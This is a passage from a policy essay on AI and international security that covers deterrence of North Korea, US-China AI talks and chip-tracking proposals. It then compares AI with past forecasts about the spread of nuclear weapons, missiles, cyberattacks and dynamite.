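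Their objection applies especially to a weaker state that has nuclear weapons. North Korea, for example, relies on mobile missile launchers that its enemies cannot easily find. *Superintelligence Strategy* suggests that advanced AI might locate all of these launchers, or make missile defences good enough to stop a retaliatory strike. North Korea could then lose its main protection without being attacked. Its hackers are very good at stealing cryptocurrency, but they might not be able to cripple a well-guarded American or Chinese AI project. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum think that a state in this position may see few ways to survive other than a military attack.

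North Korea might also do something less drastic, such as building more missiles or letting local commanders launch them if they lose contact with the capital. This would make a surprise attack on the country riskier but an accidental launch more likely. Agreement between the major powers would not necessarily calm North Korea's leaders, because a balance between Washington and Beijing would not protect a third state that both wanted to disarm. In May 2026 Washington said that it and Beijing had confirmed a "shared goal" of removing North Korea's nuclear weapons, according to Commersant's *China to buy 17 bil in US farm products per year*.

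### Reassuring a state that fears being overtaken

*Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) examines how the United States could convince adversaries that it would not use a decisive lead in AI to threaten their survival. Before starting a preventive war (a war to stop a rival from becoming too strong), an adversary would have to believe that AI can give such a lead, that the United States will get it, and that the United States would use it to destroy the adversary.

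In an invented example, North Korea's leaders put these three chances at 50, 40 and 50 per cent, which gives a 10 per cent risk of destruction if they wait. If attacking an American data centre would carry a 90 per cent risk, waiting is far safer. Reassurance that halved the chance they assign to hostile American intentions would cut the risk of waiting to 5 per cent. But if they put all three chances at 98 per cent, waiting would carry a 94 per cent risk, and attacking would look slightly better. Even modest reassurance can therefore help, as long as it comes before the leaders are almost certain that they will be destroyed if they wait.

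Promises alone are weak evidence of peaceful intent, because a government planning an attack would make them too. Spending money to show good faith is weak evidence for the same reason, since an aggressive government would pay to avoid a preventive war until it was ready to attack. Patell and Guest also point out that a large lead in AI could make today's penalties for breaking a promise seem trivial, and that a country's leaders and aims can change.

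One proposal combines several measures, none of which would be enough alone. American AI companies could write respect for other countries' sovereignty into the documents that set out how their models should behave, although developers cannot yet make models follow such rules reliably. Congress could require the president to consult it before a first strike. The government could appoint officials with a record of restraint and keep up regular diplomacy.

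More speculative measures would give an adversary stronger assurance than a promise. The United States could keep many of its AI chips in another country and use them remotely, knowing that the host would seize or destroy them if the United States attacked. It could also build weapons that work only in response to aggression. Patell and Guest accept that Washington is very unlikely to agree to such limits today.

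Recent American conduct makes reassurance harder. The Trump administration bombed Iran's nuclear sites in 2025, maintaining that it did not need approval from Congress, and in 2026 it seized Venezuela's president and went to war with Iran. A North Korean official could reasonably conclude that Kim has been spared because he has nuclear weapons. Weak states also need reassurance that lasts longer. China might accept a temporary American lead because it expects to catch up, which North Korea has no prospect of doing.

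### What rival powers could agree on

The United States and China have good reasons to cooperate against third parties. Neither would benefit from an epidemic started by terrorists or from a cyberattack that made each blame the other. They could warn each other when a criminal group misuses one of their models, share evidence after an attack that neither carried out, and require companies that sell synthetic genetic material to check their customers.

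They could also agree on ways to track AI chips. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Aarne and Petrie, 2025) proposes chips with a built-in security processor that can prove how they have been used. Two blocs that did not trust each other could each supply a processor, and the chip would lock if the two disagreed. To catch tampering at the factory, inspectors could examine one finished chip in every 1,000. Aarne and Petrie calculate that this would give a 63 per cent chance of detecting a batch of 1,000 compromised chips. By the same calculation, the chance of detecting 13 compromised chips, about the number needed to hold a very large open-weight model, would be only 1.3 per cent. The system would be much better at controlling rival governments than armed groups, and Aarne and Petrie concede that malicious actors could probably still get small amounts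 of unregistered computing power.

The United States and China took some first steps in 2026, agreeing at a May summit in Beijing to start new talks on AI safety. Former American officials quoted in *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests* (Chow, 2026) thought Washington could learn from the talks how advanced and how vulnerable China's AI was. After a September summit in Washington, both governments announced a regular AI dialogue and a communication channel for AI incidents (ChinaTechNews.com, *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI*, 2026). They also agreed to sign a memorandum on crisis communications between their armed forces, and both said that Iran should keep its commitment not to develop nuclear weapons (ABC News, *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety*, 2026).

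In November US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that Trump and Xi had agreed in Shenzhen to keep humans involved in military decisions that use AI. *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (AsiaOne, 2026) quotes him as saying both that the agreement covers "any military decisions" and that it bars AI from acting autonomously in "major military actions". If it applies only to major actions, it would leave a lot of room for autonomous drones. *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that neither government has explained how the agreement will work.

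The incident channel is more relevant to attacks by third parties, but its scope is unclear. Bessent said each side should be able to warn the other quickly about serious incidents involving its models. As of mid-November, neither government had said publicly who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert (EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026)). An accident in a Chinese laboratory would presumably count as an incident. If a militia used a Chinese model it had downloaded months earlier, it is less clear that China would have to report this, or could even detect it.

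Competition between the United States and China will probably keep their cooperation modest. Analysts who spoke to ABC News thought substantial cooperation was unlikely soon. Bessent himself called America's lead in AI the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models used in cyberattacks. Washington also tightened its restrictions on selling advanced chips to China in the week of the Shenzhen summit.

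## Earlier fears about new weapons, and what came of them

Long before modern AI, officials warned that dangerous weapons would soon spread much more widely. Some of these warnings were badly wrong, one came true more than a decade late, and one probably helped to prevent what it described. Their record offers a rough check on current warnings about AI, although AI differs from each of the earlier weapons in important ways.

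### How many countries would get the bomb

In early 1963 four countries had nuclear weapons: the United States, the Soviet Union, Britain and France. That March, President John F. Kennedy said he feared there might be 10 nuclear powers by 1970 and 15 or 20 by 1975, and that a president in the 1970s might face as many as 25 (Kennedy, *The President's News Conference*, 1963). Carnegie Endowment's *JFK on Nuclear Weapons and Non-Proliferation* (2003) quotes his earlier prediction, made as a candidate, that 10, 15 or 20 nations, including China, would have a nuclear capacity by 1964.

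In October 1964 China became only the fifth country to test a nuclear bomb. Israel probably had a bomb by 1970 and India tested one in 1974, so there were about six nuclear states in 1970 and seven in 1975. Pakistan and North Korea have since brought the number to nine. South Africa dismantled its six bombs, and Belarus, Kazakhstan and Ukraine sent the Soviet warheads on their territory to Russia in the 1990s.

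Kennedy made his forecast while defending the negotiations for a ban on nuclear tests, and he qualified it with the words "unless we are successful". The United States, the Soviet Union and Britain agreed on a partial ban that August. In 1968 they signed the Non-Proliferation Treaty, in which countries without nuclear weapons promise not to get them. The United States also promised to defend allies such as West Germany and Japan, and in the 1970s it pressed South Korea and Taiwan to stop their weapons work. Fears like Kennedy's therefore led to some of the policies that kept his forecast from coming true.

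Many countries that could have built a bomb never wanted one, so policy is only part of the explanation. In *The Spread of Nuclear Weapons*, Waltz (1981) suggested that unstable governments in particular rarely try because a bomb takes years of steady work, while their leaders are busy with immediate problems and the soldiers who might overthrow them would rather command troops. A forecast that counts every country able to build a weapon will usually be too high.

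### The Rumsfeld Commission and North Korea's missiles

In July 1998 a commission led by Donald Rumsfeld, a former US defence secretary, reported to Congress on ballistic missiles. Its nine members agreed that North Korea and Iran would be able to inflict major destruction on the United States within about five years of deciding to acquire the capability, and Iraq within ten. They added that the US government might not learn of such a decision for several years.

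At the end of August, North Korea launched a three-stage rocket, and many commentators took this as confirmation of the commission's report. In the Heritage Foundation's *The Growing Ballistic Missile Threat*, a discussion with three of the commission's members, the speaker who introduced them said that events had begun to validate the report when its ink "was hardly dry". The speaker cited the Indian and Pakistani nuclear tests as one example, but these had taken place two months before the report came out.

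Thielmann (2003), in *Rumsfeld Reprise?*, checked the forecast after five years. None of the three countries had tested a missile with even half the range of an intercontinental one, and North Korea's 1998 rocket had failed to put its small satellite into orbit. Thielmann argued that the commission had assumed steady progress from short-range rockets to long-range ones, when even advanced countries had suffered serious setbacks. Engineers have to master separate stages, accurate guidance and a warhead that survives re-entry. Thielmann's count of missile tests was right, though he was not a neutral judge, since he had worked in the State Department's intelligence bureau, the only American intelligence body that publicly dissented from the alarm.

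North Korea tested its first intercontinental missile on 4 July 2017, almost 19 years after the report. Rumsfeld's five-year forecast can still be defended if the five years began only when North Korea decided to build one. But outsiders do not know when that was, which makes the forecast nearly impossible to refute. Keeny (1998), in *The New Missile 'Threat' Gap*, pointed out that the decision could already have been years old. The forecast would therefore have fitted a missile in 1999 as well as one in 2017.

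In February 2001, the State Department's bureau forecast that only North Korea could threaten American territory with missiles that decade, and only if it ended its pause in long-range tests. This forecast was more useful because anyone could check whether the pause had ended. North Korea resumed testing in 2006, but its long-range missile failed less than a minute after launch.

Other American analysts had become more alarmist. The Los Angeles Times' *Missile Threat to U.S. ‘Serious,’ Report Warns* describes a 1999 intelligence estimate that was the first to set out what enemies could do over the next 15 years. Earlier estimates had given only what analysts thought most likely. According to Thielmann, the 1999 estimate also began to count a missile as a threat from its first flight test instead of when it was ready for use. Near the end, it acknowledged that a hostile state could deliver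 biological weapons more cheaply and effectively without a missile. Readers of AI model tests may make a similar mistake if they take a model's best laboratory result, which shows what an attacker could do with it, as a forecast.

American intelligence also missed real developments. It gave no warning of India's 1998 nuclear tests and did not expect the third stage on North Korea's rocket. In July 2017 American officials reportedly brought forward, from 2020 to 2018, their estimate of when North Korea would have a reliable nuclear missile able to reach the United States. People who dismissed the danger in 2003 were right about the next few years, but that did not make their view reliable for the next twenty.

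### Iraq's supposed weapons

In October 2002 American intelligence agencies judged that Iraq already had chemical and biological weapons and was rebuilding its nuclear programme. The United States and Britain made these weapons their main public argument for invading in March 2003.

American investigators then searched Iraq for more than a year. They found no stockpiles, apart from some old and degraded chemical shells, and no active nuclear programme. They concluded in their 2004 report that Iraq had destroyed its chemical stockpile in 1991. Saddam Hussein had wanted to keep the ability to resume weapons work once sanctions ended. He also told an American interrogator that he had feared looking weak to Iran, which helps to explain why he acted as if he were hiding weapons.

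After the 1991 Gulf War, inspectors discovered that Iraq's secret nuclear programme was much more advanced than American intelligence had believed. Analysts were determined not to underestimate Saddam Hussein again, which made them more likely to overestimate his weapons programmes before the 2003 invasion. When inspectors returned in late 2002 and found very little in more than 700 inspections, officials in Washington took this as evidence that Iraq was good at hiding things.

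A simple calculation shows the flaw in that. Suppose analysts are 90 per cent sure that a country has hidden weapons, and that a search would miss such weapons 60 per cent of the time. One search that finds nothing should lower their confidence to 84 per cent, and five independent searches that find nothing should lower it to 41 per cent. If the analysts assume that the country can hide everything, a search that finds nothing will not lower their confidence at all.

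Analysts could make the same mistake with armed groups that may be running open-weight models out of sight. An attack or a working weapon would usually leave some trace. If years pass without one, analysts should worry less about the group, even if they cannot rule out hidden work.

### The cyber Pearl Harbor

In *Defending the Nation from Cyber Attack*, a speech given in New York on 11 October 2012, US defence secretary Leon Panetta warned that a hostile state or extremist group could derail trains loaded with lethal chemicals, contaminate the water of major cities or shut down much of the power grid (Panetta, 2012). He said that several such attacks at once, together with a physical attack, could amount to a "cyber Pearl Harbor" that destroyed property and killed people. He was also pressing Congress to pass a cybersecurity bill, which gave him a reason to choose frightening examples.

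Panetta gave no date or probability, so events cannot strictly prove him wrong. As of early December 2026, no cyberattack is publicly known to have caused deaths on anything like the scale of Pearl Harbor. Several have come closer to his examples than sceptics expected. In 2017 hackers got into the safety system of a Saudi petrochemical plant, and investigators discovered them only because the plant shut down. An hour before Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022, its hackers disabled thousands of satellite modems, combining cyber and physical attacks as Panetta had described. This disrupted Ukrainian communications but did not paralyse the country.

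The known deaths from cyberattacks have been less dramatic. In 2024 a criminal gang hacked a company that tests blood for London hospitals. One of the hospital trusts later found that the resulting delay to blood tests had contributed to a patient's death. Like WannaCry, the attack was carried out for money and did its worst damage in hospitals.

The political scientist Thomas Rid made the best-known case against the idea of cyberwar in *Cyber War Will Not Take Place*, an article he expanded into a book in 2013. He argued that an act of war has to be potentially lethal, serve as a means to an end, and have a political purpose. No cyberattack had met all three conditions, and he classed the known ones as sabotage, espionage or subversion. His definition is reasonable, but a cyberattack that falls outside it could still be disastrous, for example by causing a long blackout in winter.

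Jon Lindsay, another political scientist, based his doubts on Stuxnet, the worm that damaged Iran's centrifuges. He concluded in 2013 that turning code into a weapon was so complicated that strong states benefited slightly more than weak ones. Many people had taken Stuxnet as proof that hacking favours the weak. In *A Cyber Disagreement* (Lindsay and Kello, 2014), he noted that the United States had reportedly authorised $300 million for covert projects against Iran's nuclear programme, on top of what its spy agencies already had. The attackers also needed years of planning and reconnaissance, and they held back from causing a catastrophic breakdown, apparently for fear that Iran would catch them.

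Lucas Kello argued that scholars were neglecting cyber weapons, whose harm falls between war and peace. Lindsay replied that these weapons are nearly useless for making threats, because an attacker who reveals a flaw lets the victim repair it. He expected hackers to have more success with espionage, piracy and protest. North Korea's thefts, Russia's spying and a French-speaking activist's attacks on European political parties all fit this forecast.

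He was less convincing on who would benefit. Perkovich and Levite, in *Understanding Cyber Conflict*, suggest that weaker actors may find cyber tools "uniquely attractive as power balancers". North Korea's thefts support this view, since the stolen money weakens sanctions that a much stronger country imposed. AI has also reduced the labour that made Stuxnet so expensive, though attackers still need detailed knowledge of the plant they target.

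### Waltz and Sagan on caution and accidents

Kennedy assumed that more nuclear states would mean more danger. Waltz thought they would not, as long as the weapons spread slowly. He argued that governments are careless when they expect to lose little in a war, as Britain and France did before the Crimean War in 1853 and 1854, and extremely careful when they might lose everything. In his view, even a small chance of nuclear retaliation is enough to deter a government that cares about its losses, whether or not it calculates cleverly.

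Waltz applied this to rulers whom Americans considered irrational. Idi Amin, the Ugandan dictator, killed many of his own people but stopped provoking Britain once it seemed British troops might come. Muammar Gaddafi kept Libya's border clashes with Egypt from growing into a war. Waltz thought a weak nuclear state would have to be especially cautious, because the victim of an anonymous attack might blame it and strike back.

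Scott Sagan answered him in "More Will Be Worse", a chapter of *The Spread of Nuclear Weapons*, a book that the two men wrote together under the title of Waltz's earlier paper. Sagan did not claim that the new nuclear states had irrational leaders. His point was that military organisations look after the weapons, and organisations follow routines, protect their own interests and lose sight of their larger aims. He listed three conditions for stable deterrence:

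- A state that already has the bomb must not attack a rival that is still building one.
- Both sides need weapons that would survive a first strike.
- Nobody may set off a weapon by accident or without permission.

Sagan expected military officers to endanger all three requirements for stable nuclear deterrence. For example, he thought they were more inclined than civilians to favour a preventive war, since they prefer to attack on their own terms and regard the aftermath as the politicians' job. He found such problems even in the United States, where civilian control is strong, and expected worse in countries run by soldiers.

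Arms Control Wonk's *Kenneth Waltz* (2009) calls the debate between Waltz and Sagan unfair because Waltz has to be right every time and Sagan only once. Nobody has used a nuclear weapon in war since 1945, which favours Waltz. But he also held that the chance of major war between nuclear states "approaches zero", and India and Pakistan fought over the Kargil heights in 1999, a year after both tested bombs. More than a thousand soldiers probably died. In 2022 India accidentally fired a missile into Pakistan, which is the kind of mistake Sagan had in mind, though the missile carried no warhead.

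The record on preventive attacks also supports Sagan's prediction more than his explanation. He expected such attacks and attributed them to military bias, while Waltz thought them unlikely because the victim could restart its nuclear programme. Israel bombed an Iraqi reactor in 1981, and the United States and Israel bombed Iran's nuclear sites in 2025. Elected civilians ordered these attacks, so military bias was probably not the main cause.

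Waltz's argument mostly fails for AI. It depends on a penalty so large that even a tiny chance of it deters. In an invented example, an attack has an expected gain of 50. If the attacker would lose 10,000 to retaliation, a 1 per cent chance of retaliation outweighs the gain. But if the worst likely penalty is 20, as it might be for theft by a country already under sanctions, the attacker gains even if the penalty is certain. Waltz also assumed that the weapons belonged to states with cities to lose, but a lone hacker or a sect has none. Finally, he thought slow spread was fortunate because it gives other countries time to adjust, whereas an open-weight model can spread around the world in a day.

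His claim about rulers has held up better. Kim Jong Un weighs the consequences of his actions even if he uses AI, and fear of retaliation may be one reason North Korea's hackers have concentrated on stealing money.

Most of Sagan's argument also applies to AI. The people who would put AI into weapons and warning systems work in the kinds of organisation he described, and a hurried officer may accept a model's summary because checking it is not part of the routine. A criminal running hundreds of AI agents at once has even weaker controls than the armies in Sagan's account. His remedies are harder to apply. He wanted new nuclear states to keep small arsenals, store warheads away from their missiles and put civilians in charge of them. An army could similarly keep AI systems disconnected from its weapons in peacetime, but nobody can impose such a rule on the users of a model that anyone can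 download.

### Three theories of how weapons spread

Waltz and Sagan argued about what happens after a weapon spreads. Other scholars have asked why some weapons spread quickly and others hardly at all.

Michael Horowitz argues in *The Diffusion of Military Power* (2010) that a new way of fighting spreads slowly if it is expensive or if an organisation has to change a great deal to use it. Aircraft carriers are expensive and require a navy to reorganise extensively, so few countries operate them well. Suicide bombing costs little, but it disrupts a group's habits and recruitment. Long-established groups such as the Provisional IRA and ETA never adopted it, while many younger groups did.

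In *Artificial Intelligence, International Competition, and the Balance of Power*, Horowitz (2018) says AI is more like electricity or the combustion engine, which many different machines use, than like any single weapon. He thought commercial development might spread military AI quickly and leave pioneers with little advantage. But if armed forces found civilian AI hard to adapt, that would favour rich pioneers such as the United States and China.

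On this theory, AI should spread first to uses that are cheap and require little reorganisation. The Iranian propaganda offices fit this well. So do the North Korean IT workers who rely on Claude, since they do the same job as before with a better tool. Kimsuky, the North Korean hacking group, had money and trained staff but was still collecting tutorials, so organisation may be holding it back more than cost. The activist is harder for the theory to explain, because AI let one person do what Anthropic thinks had until recently required a team. This suggests that the technology can reduce the need for an organisation.

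*Why China Has Not Caught Up Yet* (Gilli and Gilli, 2018) argues that advanced weapons are hard to copy. Before the First World War, Germany was able to build a battleship comparable to Britain's *Dreadnought*. A century later, China was struggling to match American fighter jets, despite the internet and extensive spying. Gilli and Gilli explain that weapons have become so much more complex that a copier has to solve most of the original maker's problems again. In War on the Rocks, they give the example of software with 5.9 defects per 1,000 lines. A modern fighter has several million lines, and at that rate each million would contain 5,900 defects, any of which might ruin a mission.

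This implies that AI will not let weak actors copy the most advanced weapons. The case of the missile engineers in Yemen supports this so far, since their guided rocket apparently failed its test. So does the case of North Korea, which has not shown what AI does in its missiles. The laboratory trial in which beginners did no better with AI also fits, at least for the models of 2025. But the theory fits AI models themselves poorly, because someone who downloads a model has the finished product, while a spy who steals the plans of a jet still has to build it. AI is also getting better at finding defects in software, which may weaken one of the barriers that Gilli and Gilli describe.

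Audrey Kurth Cronin studies weapons that need no such skill. In *Terrorist Innovation in the Digital Age*, she distinguishes closed technologies, such as nuclear weapons, whose spread governments can limit, from open ones that people can buy. Her main historical example is dynamite, which Alfred Nobel invented in the 1860s for peaceful use and which anarchists and nationalists soon turned into bombs. According to War on the Rocks, she counted 1,291 bombings and found that the vast majority took place within 150 miles of a factory making high explosives. With AI, distance from the producer no longer matters. Even for dynamite, the pattern does not prove that supply caused the attacks, since factories tend to stand in industrial regions, where there were also more people to recruit and more targets.

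Cronin believes that small groups can now do three things that used to require a national army: mobilise people, strike at a distance and combine complicated systems. Cartel and Houthi drone attacks support her claim about striking at a distance. Copies of the hacking framework ARTEX also circulated after its developer withdrew it, as she would expect. Her theory is less informative about biological weapons, since information about them is widely available but no small group has yet caused mass deaths with them.

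In *Roundtable XII-14* (Law, Avant and colleagues, 2021), a set of reviews of Cronin's book, Deborah Avant objects that new technology helps malevolent states as well as private groups. The hacking cases support her point, since Russian intelligence was among the most capable users of AI. She adds that terrorists are attracted to technology that is low in cost and easy to use, but these same qualities make it useful to everyone else. Regulators cannot easily make a technology less attractive to terrorists without also making it less useful to other people.

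The theories conflict less than they appear to, because they apply to different activities. Cronin's theory best explains who can run an existing model, and Horowitz's best explains who can make it part of the work of an army or a spy agency. The difficulty that Gilli and Gilli describe is still the main obstacle to building a missile or an AI system that rivals the leading ones.

### The capabilities compared

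The table gives rough judgements about how AI differs from older weapons.

| Capability | Scarce input | Ease of copying | Visibility to inspectors | Ease of attribution | Benefit to defenders |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear weapons | Enriched uranium or plutonium | Very hard | High, because of large plants and tests | High for a missile, lower for a smuggled bomb | Deter attacks but do not block them |
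| Chemical weapons | Controlled ingredients and safe handling | Moderate for states, hard for small groups | Moderate, because ordinary factories look similar | Moderate, because samples identify the poison but not always the user | Small |
| Biological weapons | Tacit laboratory skill | Hard to make, though germs then multiply | Low | Low, because an outbreak may look natural | Large, since the same research yields vaccines |
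| Long-range missiles | Engines, guidance and test flights | Hard | High, because satellites see launches | High | Moderate, through interceptors |
| Cyberattacks | Unknown flaws and skilled people | Easy once others have the code | Very low | Slow and often disputed | Large, since the same tools find flaws to repair |
| Small drones | Pilots and electronic parts | Easy | Low | Moderate, because wreckage shows the parts but not always the sender | Large, for scouting and interception |
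| AI models | Advanced chips and engineers, mainly for training | Very easy after publication | Moderate for large training projects, almost none for local use | Low, unless a provider has records | Potentially large, if defenders act quickly |

The AI row covers both training a leading model and running a published one. Chip controls can limit training but mostly cannot limit the use of published models, so a treaty could cover training and still fail to reach most of the actors in this field. Perry World House's *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025), a collection of expert essays, argues that traditional arms control is poorly suited to advanced AI and proposes alternatives, including an "AI cartel" that would separate military from civilian uses.

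The last column is the least certain. In 2019 CNAS's *Artificial Intelligence, Foresight, and the Offense-Defense Balance* called AI's effect on that balance one of the most important open questions, and it remains unresolved. AI helps defenders only if they use it, whereas a government's vaccine stockpile can protect people who did nothing to prepare.

### Where each comparison helps and misleads

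The nuclear comparison is useful for thinking about controls. Fewer countries acquired nuclear weapons than Kennedy had warned, partly because governments worked for decades to limit their spread, and chips, like uranium, give governments something physical to control. The comparison is misleading when it leads people to divide countries into a few that have AI and many that do not. Almost everyone already has some AI, so it is more useful to count the actors that can do a particular kind of damage with it.

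Missiles are the better guide to any use of AI that depends on work in a factory or laboratory. The Rumsfeld Commission underestimated how long it takes to make hardware work, and forecasts of AI-designed weapons could easily make the same mistake. But missile programmes are easier to observe, because satellites can detect tests and a state usually needs several before it has a reliable weapon. An open-weight model can gain a dangerous skill without any public test, and its users may discover the skill before its developer does. Forecasts can therefore also understate a threat, as they did when experts underestimated what existing models could do in biology.

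Many people assumed that Saddam was hiding weapons because of his reputation, not because of good evidence. People could easily make the same mistake by assuming that Iran or North Korea is behind the next serious AI-assisted attack. However, investigators have examined the code, servers and money trails of North Korean hackers in detail, so dismissing those findings because of Iraq would also mean judging by reputation instead of evidence.

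Panetta's warning is the closest to the present ones, and attackers are using AI for many of the same break-ins. Pearl Harbor was a poor comparison because it encouraged people to wait for one spectacular attack, while hackers stole billions of dollars and disrupted hospitals year after year. Lindsay also pointed out that Japan's surprise attack on Pearl Harbor did not make it stronger than the United States, and that Japan lost the war.

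Dynamite is a closer comparison to AI in some ways because it was cheap, useful and available to anyone. But a bomber uses up his dynamite and has to get more. Britain tightened its law on explosives in 1883, during a bombing campaign by Irish republicans, and the police could then arrest people for possessing explosives. A copied AI model doesn't run out, and possessing one is normally legal.

Exaggerated warnings and missed ones both lead to deaths, and how much evidence a government needs depends on what it plans to do about the danger. In an invented example, a disaster would cause 100 units of loss. A precaution that causes 2 units of loss and halves the risk is worth taking if the chance of disaster is above 4 per cent. A war that causes 60 units and removes the risk completely is worth fighting only if the chance is above 60 per cent, and real wars rarely remove a risk completely.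 Weak evidence can therefore justify repairing the software at a water plant or checking orders for synthetic genetic material, but it could not justify the invasion of Iraq.
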